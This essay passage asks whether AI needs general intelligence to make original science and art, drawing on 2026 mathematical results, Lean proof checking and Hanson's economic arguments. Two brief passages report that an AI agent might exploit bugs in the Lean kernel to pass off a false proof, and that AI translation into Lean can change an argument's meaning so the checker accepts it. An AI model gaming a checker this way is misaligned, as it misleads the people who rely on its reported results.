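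Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. An earlier version of talkie could name the American president of 1936 and some of the laws he signed, and the current version has some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later knowledge can get in through new introductions and footnotes in old books, or through books with wrong dates. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses, but still don't think they caught everything.

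Later knowledge can also enter a model when developers turn it into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers, and after this training the earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those in internet articles. To keep later knowledge out, Luo and colleagues trained their model on answers that used only words from the historical source, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this".

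Checking for leaks is also difficult. One method compares the probabilities a model assigns to descriptions of events from different years. Luo and colleagues found that models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to events after the cutoff, while a modern model showed little change. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, reports a similar drop in a model whose training collection included the history book used for the test. A drop in probability therefore doesn't prove that the cutoff worked.

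So far, these models have done very little that is new. Levine and colleagues showed theirs a few example programs in Python, which nobody could have written in 1930, and then gave it 100 tries at each of a set of programming problems. It solved a small share of them, far fewer than a model trained on the modern web. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a slight change to an example. For the most impressive answer, the model saw a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of how to reverse an operation, but inventing a style or a theory would take far more.

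The models are also weak in general, so their failures are weak evidence of what a strong system could do with the same cutoff. On a test of easy school science questions, talkie scored 55.8 per cent and Luo and colleagues' model 43.3 per cent. A modern model with 4 billion parameters, fewer than either, scored 77.4 per cent, though some of the questions would have made no sense in 1913. Levine and colleagues' model improved slowly at programming as its size increased, and they think there is enough old text to train a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than those that now prove conjectures.

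*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) notes that a project called Machina Mirabilis has already attempted a version of Hassabis's test. It also suggests building artificial worlds with hidden laws and testing whether an AI system can find them. The answers couldn't leak, because the laws appear in no book. If systems passed both kinds of test and still didn't revolutionize real physics, the remaining theories might simply be too complicated or too hard to test, for people as well as machines.

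### The cutoff test for music

Nobody seems to have run Goertzel's version with a model trained on music up to 1900, and it would be harder to run fairly than the physics version. Few recordings from before 1900 exist, so the model would have to learn mostly from written scores. Those would include some ragtime, such as Scott Joplin's "Maple Leaf Rag", published in 1899. But musicians passed on much of the African and African American music behind jazz by ear, so it would be missing from the training data.

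Hip hop is an even less fair example. DJs in New York created it in the 1970s by playing the drum breaks on two copies of the same record. Composers in 1900 had no funk records or DJ turntables, so no one then would have passed this test either. A fairer test would give the model each decade's inventions and events in order, and check whether it did anything new with them.

It is also unclear what would count as passing. General relativity makes definite predictions, so physicists could recognise an equivalent theory even in unfamiliar notation. But jazz was only one of the styles that could have developed from earlier music. A model might produce a different one that is just as good, and the judges would have no original to compare it with. They could only play it to people and see whether anyone wanted to hear more.

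Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A model that came up with jazz without any jazz in its training data would be creative in the first sense, which is enough to show that it can go well beyond that data. Failing to come up with jazz would show much less, because hardly any human musicians have started a style, and nobody concludes that the rest lack general intelligence.

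Goertzel has a partial answer to this objection. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2023, he imagined a world of eight billion language models, each good enough to graduate from a music college. He thought they would keep recycling what they had and never produce a new Thelonious Monk. This is a better comparison, because jazz came from a community of musicians. But he based the prediction largely on the design of 2023's models, and nobody has tried the experiment with newer ones.

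### Audiences and experience

A style also needs people to take it up. In 2025, pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli spread across the internet after image generators became good at making them. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes their success partly to the models' ability and partly to how people shared and responded to the pictures. The style was already decades old, and a new one would depend at least as much on people's response. If a machine had composed the first jazz record in 1890 and nobody had danced to it, we probably wouldn't call it the start of jazz.

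Performers and listeners also share experiences that a machine hasn't had. In his 2023 paper, Goertzel links the models' failure as artists to their inability to relate a goal to a life of their own. A person writes a song because of a divorce or a strike, and that affects how the song turns out. This may well be true, but it is separate from the argument about generalisation. A system could be excellent at solving unfamiliar problems without having been poor or in love, so AGI might not be enough to produce a new genre like the blues.

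AGI may not be necessary if people do the choosing. For example, a new style could begin if a generator without general intelligence produced 10,000 strange pieces of music, and a producer listened to them, released three and built a following for one. The producer would supply the judgement, and this process might need far fewer people than the music industry now employs.

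## Does automating science require AGI?

Goertzel argued in 2023 that original science, like original art, needs AGI. Since then, AI systems have got much further in mathematics than in starting musical styles. One reason may be that proofs are easier to check. A computer can reject the wrong proofs among 10,000 attempts, while a producer who wants three good pieces out of 10,000 has to listen to them.

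### Goertzel's claim about leaps

In the November 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Goertzel described surprising research as a series of leaps, each of which surprises experts in the field. He thought language models mostly recombined a field's existing knowledge and were bad at proposing even one hypothesis that would surprise most experts, let alone making a well-organised series of leaps.

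Goertzel argued that people can do this because they form abstractions. Our ancestors learned to abstract because it helped them act in the world. For example, an early human who had survived five kinds of animal attack was better off if she could anticipate a sixth. He saw little evidence that language models were learning such abstractions.

Goertzel had tested GPT-4 on some new mathematics that he and his friend Greg Meredith had made up. It built on a discovery by the computer scientist Conor McBride that data structures have derivatives. A pair of items of type *X* can be written as *X*². If one item is missing, one item remains and the hole can be on the left or the right, which gives 2*X*, the derivative of *X*² in ordinary calculus. A triple, *X*³, with one item missing gives 3*X*² in the same way. Goertzel and Meredith defined a directional derivative for data structures, which they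 thought nobody had done before.

Given their definition, GPT-4 worked out whether the chain rule and the product rule applied, and how to use the definition for gradient descent, the step-by-step search that developers use to train neural networks. When Goertzel asked for a second derivative, it proposed a bad one, and it found a different one only after he explained the problem. He thought the result might be good enough for a master's thesis, though not a world-class one.

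People came up with the original idea, and GPT-4 couldn't tell when it had misunderstood that idea. Goertzel pointed out that there is no obvious measure of right and wrong here. A second derivative can be consistent and still lead nowhere, and mathematicians rely on taste to tell which definitions will lead to interesting theorems. His host said the model had no deep judgement.

The host also objected that most scientists don't make leaps either, because they get funding for ideas that are probably correct. Goertzel agreed, and said it wouldn't surprise him if GPT-6 could write an average master's thesis in science, since some theses are fairly predictable.

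### Mathematics in 2026

He badly underestimated GPT-6, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, describes new results that an early internal version of the model produced on ten open problems. Finding all ten solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000 in computing. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

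In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems and withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had started with about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). So it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. Only six months earlier, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had described an attempt at ten research-level problems whose answers were hard to judge without experts.

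These problems vary greatly in importance, as Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says of AI's mathematical results in general. But some of the year's results would have made any mathematician famous. Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

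In November, OpenAI released a proof about how many operations it takes to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³. Researchers had spent decades reducing the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI claims it is 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. With the best possible method, doubling the size of very large tables would multiply the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. OpenAI's model had to find a faster method and prove that no other method could do better.

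On 2 December, Anthropic published an answer to the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself, as a rotation in three dimensions does with its axis. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that does not. According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Three separate checking programs accepted the Lean version. The audit also confirmed that the proof concerned the right kind of space, which mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples for a broader kind.

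### How Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis

The best-documented case is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer, though irregularly, as numbers get larger. Integrating 1 ÷ ln *t* from *t* = 2 to *t* = *x* gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to *x*. For a trillion, the estimate is only about 38,000 higher than the actual count of 37,607,912,018. Nobody could prove that the estimate stayed this accurate as *x* kept growing.

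Riemann connected the error to the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex values of *s* where the sum itself makes no sense. He proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, this function is zero only when the real part of *s* is ½. If so, the error in the estimate can't be much larger than

√*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π,

which is about 1.1 million when *x* is a trillion.

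Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, works by counting points on a curve. Suppose there are *N* points, and you can construct a polynomial of degree *D* that is zero at all of them with multiplicity *M*, so its first *M* − 1 derivatives are also zero there. A polynomial of degree *D* can't have more than *D* zeros, counting each one as often as its multiplicity. So *N* × *M* is at most *D*, and *N* is at most *D* ÷ *M*. With a degree of 1,000 and a multiplicity of 10, there can be at most 100 points.

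This argument is hard to move to whole numbers because you can't differentiate a whole number, so there is no obvious source of multiplicity. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a way round this with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a corresponding setting for the real problem. There they looked at chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift would imitate some of the missing multiplicity. Claude suggested that the chain should be √*X* lifts long for primes up to *X*, or a million lifts for primes up to a trillion.

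Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians, and said there had been tens of others like it. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis on 16 November. The work therefore took less than six weeks and built partly on a competitor's work.

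### How people checked the proof

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Nobody could read it all, but a mathematician can trust a Lean proof without reading it, provided that the theorem at the end is the right one and the checking program works.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed within a day that Alpöge's theorem stated the hypothesis correctly and that its proof was valid. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three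 standard axioms, so Alpöge and Claude hadn't added an assumption that made the problem easy.

The checking program itself could also have been faulty. In Lean, a small program called the kernel has to approve every proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models found a number of bugs in the Lean kernel and similar programs during 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner hadn't seen any agent do this without being asked. He wrote a new checker, with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem. It accepted Alpöge's proof, as did several checkers other people had written in different programming languages.

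The hypothesis is therefore true, but mathematicians don't yet understand why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the argument and got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Alpöge expects people to simplify it a great deal. Until they do, it is hard to tell how much other mathematicians can learn from it.

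### Was Goertzel wrong?

Goertzel said that systems like these couldn't make several surprising leaps in a row, but on a plain reading, the Riemann proof contradicts this. The proof is also a fairer test than most because the mathematician Terence Tao had judged the problem's difficulty in advance. He said in March 2026 that people prize problems like this partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes this remark and reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

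Matrix multiplication is another good test. The minimum number of steps it takes grows roughly as the matrix size raised to some exponent. If researchers expect that exponent to be 2 and a model proves that it is 9/4, the model can't have reached that result by repeating what the field believed.

In Goertzel's defence, he was predicting in 2023 only what the next few versions would fail to do, and his argument excluded future systems with radically different designs or learning methods. It did include language models that direct other programs, such as a calculator, so it also covers a language model that uses Lean. Claude and GPT-6 may differ from the models of 2023 in more important ways, but their makers don't publish enough for outsiders to tell. His wider claim, that improving such models step by step won't produce an AI with every human ability, doesn't depend on what they can do in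 mathematics.

His reason for the claim now looks weaker. He thought people had learned to form useful abstractions by living in a body and pursuing goals, but Claude found some very useful ones without ever having lived in a body. Embodied experience may still matter for other subjects.

### Are these systems already AGI?

One could conclude instead that Goertzel was right that science needs general intelligence, and that AI systems now have it. Adapting an argument about polynomials to whole numbers means applying knowledge in a new setting, which is part of what he means by general intelligence. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 make this conclusion more plausible, since those games have nothing to do with number theory.

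But an AI can surprise experts without being general. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators first took for a mistake. The move was original and excellent, but AlphaGo could only play Go. Claude is much broader than AlphaGo, but its originality might also be limited to subjects where it can find out whether it has succeeded. Williams accepts that AI might be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, and Patel's complaint about his video editor suggests that this may already be the case.

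The proofs show that AI systems can go well beyond their training data in mathematics, but not how far this ability extends. Whether it amounts to AGI matters less than whether the same systems can do original work in sciences that have no proof checkers.

### Why checking makes leaps easier

Checking each step can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs to find an argument. Suppose an argument needs five surprising steps, and a model has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each one on any attempt. If it can check each step before moving on, it needs about 100 attempts per step, or 500 in all. If it can check only the finished argument, it must get all five steps right at once, which takes about 10 billion attempts. Without any check, it would have no way to identify the right argument even if it produced one.

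A machine with poor intuition can therefore make five leaps in a row, as long as it checks the result of each one before making the next. Goertzel assumed that every leap needed good judgement. Checking can replace some of that judgement with computing power, which is much easier to buy.

Lean doesn't replace all of it. Lean can confirm that a step is true, but not that the step helps prove the theorem. There are endless true statements that don't help, so somebody has to decide which ones are worth proving. Alpöge did this at the beginning of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, and by his account Claude did much of it later.

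Some results that come with Lean code have not been completely checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45 per cent of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the same post as reporting that the code for around 38 of 290 theorems doesn't even state the main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but its code covers only one corollary. OpenAI published whatever code went with each paper and never claimed that the code covered more than it did.

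A correct Lean proof can also accompany a faulty written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating an argument into Lean may change the argument's meaning to get something Lean accepts. They say this happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, and that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. The theorem is still proved as long as the Lean statement is right, but a student who learns from the written proof could learn a mistake.

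More than half of the 722 papers had no Lean code, so the model could evidently do mathematics without a machine checking the final text. It may still have learned to do mathematics from problems whose answers a machine could check.

### Physics calculations and elliptic curves

Physics is a useful comparison because models have fewer machine-checked proofs to learn from. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to a day. The model got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then discovered that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

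AI systems are therefore good at more than machine-checked proofs. But each of these calculations had a definite answer, and a physicist had already worked out what to calculate. In Goertzel's terms, the model was turning the crank, though on much harder problems than the derivatives in his example.

The search for high-rank elliptic curves shows that being able to check answers easily isn't enough for a breakthrough. An elliptic curve comes from an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Its rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions in fractions from which one can build infinitely many others. A computer can confirm that a given set of solutions is independent, which should make the search well suited to AI. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*,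 published by Quanta Magazine in November, reports that these searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody has settled whether ranks can grow without limit.

OpenAI's model also left more than 3,600 of its 4,000 problems without a published result, even though a correct proof of any of them would have been just as easy to check. Some of those problems may be too hard for any current method, and others may need an idea that more attempts won't produce.

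### Experiments

In most sciences, researchers check ideas with experiments instead of a proof checker. Experiments are cheapest when they run on a computer, as many in AI research do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small AI models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

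This is original research outside mathematics, so proofs can't fully explain AI's success. It fits the view of Catalini and colleagues that machines can take over whatever people can measure, since each fault had a score that the agents could try to improve. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to anything that people can definitely test, including AI research. The agents' task was relatively easy, though, because somebody had already identified the faults and worked out how to measure them.

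Experiments on living things take longer. *Robin* (Ghareeb and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example of AI-led laboratory science, using a group of AI agents of the same name from the research organisation FutureHouse. The agents read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, proposed experiments and analysed the results. They suggested treating the disease with ripasudil, a drug doctors already used for glaucoma. People carried out the experiments on cells in a dish, so the project didn't establish whether the drug helps patients.

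Better models can shorten the reading and the analysis, but they can't make cells grow faster. If each of the 500 attempts in the example above is a test that takes a week, running them one at a time would take almost ten years. A laboratory that can run 50 tests at once would need two weeks for each of the five steps, or ten weeks in all. More equipment would help a good deal, whether people or robots operate it, and more intelligence would also help if it reduced the number of tests needed.

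### Judging research

Researchers constantly have to decide which ideas are worth trying before they have any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make this judgement by asking them to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance.

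Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to 50 per cent and one scored below that. Systems had become much better at proving theorems over the same few months, so the skills needed for mathematics don't seem to produce this kind of judgement.

The test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which proposals will work. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks when it correctly disagreed with them. Ruling this out would require carrying out both proposals in each pair and comparing the results, which would cost far more than asking for opinions. But it would be surprising if a model with excellent judgement agreed with experts no more often than chance.

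Anthropic's own figures seem to suggest otherwise. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If models are poor judges of research, they may also misjudge who led it. The rise is large enough that something has probably changed, but a system can lead a project day to day after a person has decided it is worth doing.

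### Choosing problems and inventing concepts

People chose nearly all the problems behind this year's famous results. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, the local smoothing conjecture dates from 1991, and OpenAI gave its model a list of problems. This is partly because companies that want attention naturally choose famous problems, so it doesn't prove that models couldn't pose good ones. But models get a lot of help with well-known open problems, because generations of mathematicians have already decided that these problems matter, stated them precisely and found out which approaches fail.

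A program could easily generate a million new conjectures overnight, and Lean could confirm some of them, but hardly any would interest a mathematician. Choosing among them requires the taste Goertzel was talking about when he complained about GPT-4's second derivative.

It is harder to say whether machines have invented new concepts. Claude's long chains of theta lifts and the operator that settled the invariant subspace problem both look like new concepts, but each was used to answer an old question. Mathematicians value a concept such as the zeta function mainly because it stays useful for questions its inventor never considered, and nobody can know within weeks whether these will too. Mathematicians can hardly begin to find out while the Riemann proof remains unreadable.

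AI systems have thus taken over a good deal of proving and calculating, and some of the experimental work that a computer can run and score. Laboratory work still depends on people and equipment. People also do most of the judging and choosing, and the evidence on inventing concepts is mixed. Goertzel was wrong, at least in mathematics, about surprising leaps, which he thought were the part of science most safe from automation, but he was closer to the truth about judgement.

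Even so, judgement may not require AGI. Scientific archives hold millions of old proposals and records of their outcomes, and a developer could train a model to predict which ones succeeded. A closed-scope system might learn to judge ordinary research this way, just as other systems learned to imitate published writers. It would be least reliable for proposals unlike any in the archives, which include many of the most important ones. For now, it is more practical for a researcher to supply the judgement, as Alpöge did when working with Claude. Alpöge knew which setting to look in, and that was enough for Claude to do most of the rest. A field could therefore automate much of its research long before it could do without researchers.

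## Does the need for AGI depend on how fast society advances?

Faster research would also change work outside research. A new drug gives pharmacists something to learn, and new software can change what accountants do, though a new theorem makes no difference to a hotel's night manager. A system trained on last year's accounting would then be slightly out of date, and this would happen sooner if discoveries came faster.

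People have credited Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, with the idea that automation depends more on how fast society advances than on whether machines have general intelligence. This could mean two things. The first is that fast-changing work needs more general intelligence. Systems trained on a society's past could do nearly all of its work if it hardly changed, but not if it reorganised that work every few years. The second is that society advances slowly, in many small steps, whatever the latest AI can do, so automation will be slow too.

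Hanson has argued for the second idea for many years, but he doesn't seem to have argued for the first, which is closer to Goertzel's point that a language model's scope is tied to what people knew when developers trained it. The first idea is mostly arithmetic, while the second is a forecast that events could prove wrong.

### How long does new work stay new?

In a 2022 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Goertzel pointed out that he and his host had both learned to use the internet, although evolution hadn't prepared them for it and their universities hadn't taught it. They learned by trial and error, as office workers everywhere later did. A closed-scope system trained in 1985 couldn't have learned this work until people had done enough of it to provide examples.

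People also need fewer examples than AI systems do. The host, Jim Rutt, estimated that he had played 2,500 to 5,000 sessions of 200 or 300 different war games, and he could usually play a new one well quite quickly. He contrasted this with AI systems that play a single game hundreds of millions of times.

The share of work that is too new for a system therefore depends on how fast new work appears and how long the system takes to learn it. As an illustration, suppose that new kinds of work replace a share *d* of all work each year. People have to do a new kind of work for *D* years before there are enough examples of it, and developers update the model every *L* years. Once the examples exist, the next update could be anything from zero to *L* years away, or *L*/2 on average. New work therefore stays out of the model's reach for an average of *D* + *L*/2 years, and the share of all work that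 is out of reach is about

*d* × (*D* + *L*/2).

If gathering examples takes a year and developers update the model once a year, the model can do new work an average of 18 months after that work appears. When new work replaces 2 per cent of the total each year, an average of 3 per cent is too new for the model to do. When it replaces 30 per cent, the average is 45 per cent, rising from 30 per cent just after an update to 60 per cent just before the next one.

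The formula used for the table assumes that new work always replaces the oldest work. If new work instead replaces existing work at random, some new tasks disappear before the model has learned them, and the 45 per cent falls to about 41 per cent.

| New work each year | Examples take 2 years, yearly updates | Examples take 1 year, yearly updates | Examples take 3 months, quarterly updates | Examples take 1 week, weekly updates |
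|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 3% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5% | 3% | 0.8% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 25% | 15% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 75% | 45% | 11% | 0.9% |

A generally intelligent system could attempt new work straight away, as a good employee does, so these percentages are roughly the share of work for which AGI would make a difference. They don't include the rare situations that a system misses in familiar work.

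Faster learning can make up for a great deal of change. Suppose one society replaces 2 per cent of its work every year and another replaces 30 per cent. A system that learns in weeks misses a smaller share of the work in the second society than a system that learns in 18 months misses in the first. But developers have to gather examples faster as well as update the model more often. If they update the model every three months and examples still take a year to gather, the share missed in the second society only falls from 45 per cent to 34.

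Weekly learning is still some way off, at least where mistakes are dangerous. Waymo took two to three months to correct how its cars handled closed construction zones, even though it had strong reasons to move quickly.

### How fast does work change?

The Carnegie Endowment reports that 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. If the change was steady, new professions replaced about 1.2 per cent of jobs a year (the first row of the table). At that rate, less than 2 per cent of work would be too new for a system with an 18-month delay.

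The 1.2 per cent figure is only a rough guide to *d*. It is inflated by new professions that consist largely of old tasks under a new name, but it also leaves out changes to the work within old professions, which would raise it. For example, a secretary in 2018 had the same job title as one in 1940 but did quite different work.

The formula also shows that the claim that *most* paid work does not need AGI would hold in a much faster-changing society than Goertzel's figure of 95 per cent would. With an 18-month delay, a closed-scope system could keep doing more than half of all work until about 33 per cent of it was new each year, nearly thirty times the historical rate. The 95 per cent figure fails once *d* passes about 3.3 per cent, even if the system does all the older work perfectly.

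The delay also depends on how many people do the task. Suppose a system needs a million examples, and each worker produces ten a day. If 20,000 people do a new task, they produce enough examples in five working days. If only 25 people do it, they need 4,000 working days, or about 16 years, and the task may well have changed again by then. A system that needed only 1,000 examples could learn the 25-person task in four working days. For tasks that few people do, faster learning mostly means learning from fewer examples, which is more a step towards AGI than an alternative to it.

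Old examples can also become wrong. When a government changes a tax rule, every return filed under the old rule becomes a bad precedent, and a program that looks for the closest past case will still apply the old rule. Language models can often avoid this mistake if somebody gives them the new rule. Following a written instruction that contradicts most of their training data requires some generalisation, though less than working out a new job from scratch.

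A single rate of change for the whole of society also hides differences between kinds of work. Goertzel told The Jim Rutt Show in November 2023 that supermarkets' automatic checkouts were still pretty bad while other technology was advancing extremely fast. He thought fast progress in a few well-chosen places would be enough to transform everything. As an invented example, suppose a tenth of all work changes by 40 per cent a year and the rest by 1 per cent. With an 18-month delay, 60 per cent of the fast-changing work is out of reach but only 1.5 per cent of the rest, so the average of about 7 per cent describes neither group.

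Software engineering is probably in the fast-changing group now. Directing AI agents is common work at Anthropic today, but it hardly existed three years ago. A hotel night manager's job is in the slow-changing group, where the pace of change has little effect on whether a machine could take over the job.

### When AI speeds up the change

So far the calculation has treated *d* as fixed, but automation itself changes what people do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that new work would replace 2 per cent of the total each year without AI and 30 per cent if AI could do everything that already existed. Between these extremes, the rate rises in proportion to the share of work that AI can do. If *u* is the share out of reach, then

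*d* = 0.02 + 0.28 × (1 − *u*).

With an 18-month delay, *u* is also 1.5 × *d*. Both equations hold when *d* is about 21 per cent and *u* is about 32 per cent.

The change partly limits itself because AI brings new kinds of work faster, and since it can't do that work, it does a smaller share of the total and causes less change. If the system learns within four and a half months on average, *u* falls to 10 per cent and *d* rises to 27. Faster learning lets AI do more of the work, which makes society change faster. The weakest part is the straight-line relationship between how much work AI does and how fast society changes, since a few breakthroughs in the right places might speed up change far more than automating a million ordinary jobs.

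Goertzel describes a much more extreme case, an imaginary world of eight billion college-graduate language models that would only recycle what they had. He told The Jim Rutt Show that he didn't think it "would ever advance very fast". A society that stopped advancing would not need AGI, because *d* in the formula would fall towards zero and the models could go on doing nearly all the work indefinitely.

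The pace of change can determine how much general intelligence is needed, and the supply of general intelligence can also determine the pace of change. A society that relied on closed-scope systems would change slowly, which would suit those systems well. A society with many inventive people, or with AGI, would keep producing work that closed-scope systems couldn't yet do.

Goertzel's imaginary world contains no people, though. In the real world, companies could leave routine work to machines and pay more people to invent things, and society might then advance faster than it does now. His prediction also depends on the belief that such models can't make surprising leaps, and the mathematical results of 2026 have made that belief much harder to defend.

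### Hanson's case for slow automation

In *The Economic Singularity* (2016), the writer Calum Chace argued that most people would be unable to work for money within a few decades. His premises were that machines can in principle do the tasks that make up our jobs, are approaching or overtaking us at handling language and images, and are improving exponentially. Hanson replied in a review that all three could have been true for centuries, and that the outcome Chace predicted might still be centuries away. Chace's main evidence seemed to be impressive demonstrations, which were also the main evidence in every previous automation boom.

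Chace noted in the book that Hanson expects machines to make most people unemployed eventually, though probably not for centuries.

Hanson also pointed out that exponential progress in technology is consistent with a fairly constant rate of job losses. Suppose the easiest task needs one unit of computing power, the hardest needs 10²⁰, and each tenfold step in between contains 5 per cent of all tasks. If computers become ten times more powerful every five years, they take over another 5 per cent of tasks every five years, or 1 per cent a year.

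The same example shows that steady progress can be fast. If computers became ten times more powerful every year, they would take over 5 per cent of tasks a year, and all of them in 20 years instead of 100. A reader of Hanson's review made a similar point against Chace: the American stock market has also grown exponentially for over a century, at less than 10 per cent a year. Predicting a date from exponential growth requires knowing the doubling time and how much more growth is needed.

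Hanson set out his view of AI more fully in AI Impacts' September 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He described earlier booms of interest and concern in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s. Each time, people pointed to machines that could do something new and remarkable. In the 1960s, many thought that a machine able to play chess would be able to do anything. He said that researchers with long experience could list the simplifying assumptions that made each success possible. He would be very surprised if one of them said human-level AI was almost there.

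Hanson put a lot of weight on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. One measure is the share of citations that go to a field's most-cited papers, which is fairly small in every academic field. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have also risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, with jumps making up only a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas matter, but they usually need many small ones before they work. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but not an unusually large one for 70 years of computing.

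Human-level AI is much more likely to arrive surprisingly early if progress is lumpy, meaning that it depends on a few large breakthroughs rather than many small ones. Hanson gave the example of human-level AI that is two centuries away on average and depends on a single breakthrough. The chance of getting it in any one year is then 1 in 200, and the chance within ten years is about 5 per cent. If it instead takes two equally hard breakthroughs, one after the other, with the same total average of 200 years, the chance of both within ten years is about 0.5 per cent. If it takes five, the chance is about 1 in 150,000.

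The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends on the figure of two centuries. Hanson reached his estimate of at least a century in 2012 by asking AI researchers how much progress their own fields had made and assuming the same rate would continue. For example, a field that had covered a tenth of the distance to human ability in 20 years would need another 180. Such estimates assume that researchers know how far away human ability is and that progress doesn't speed up. The calculation about breakthroughs also assumes that one breakthrough doesn't hasten the next, but if AI does part of the research, each one can make later ones quicker.

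### Intelligence as a large collection of tools

Hanson's view of intelligence is part of why he expects slow progress. In the AI Impacts interview, he argued that most of the value of tools comes from fairly specific ones, and that a mind is probably a large collection of tools that are not fully general. Organisms and industries improve through many small additions, even if a textbook can reduce a subject to a few simple principles. He said that even insects deal with so many small, messy problems that nobody in 2019 could have built a machine to solve them all, with any amount of computing power.

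This resembles Goertzel's description of language models as huge collections of special cases. Goertzel takes it as a reason to think such models lack general intelligence, whereas Hanson suspects that human intelligence is largely such a collection too. If Hanson is right, automation doesn't depend on a breakthrough called AGI, and no breakthrough will provide all the remaining tools at once. Each kind of work can be automated only after somebody has built enough of the particular tools it needs.

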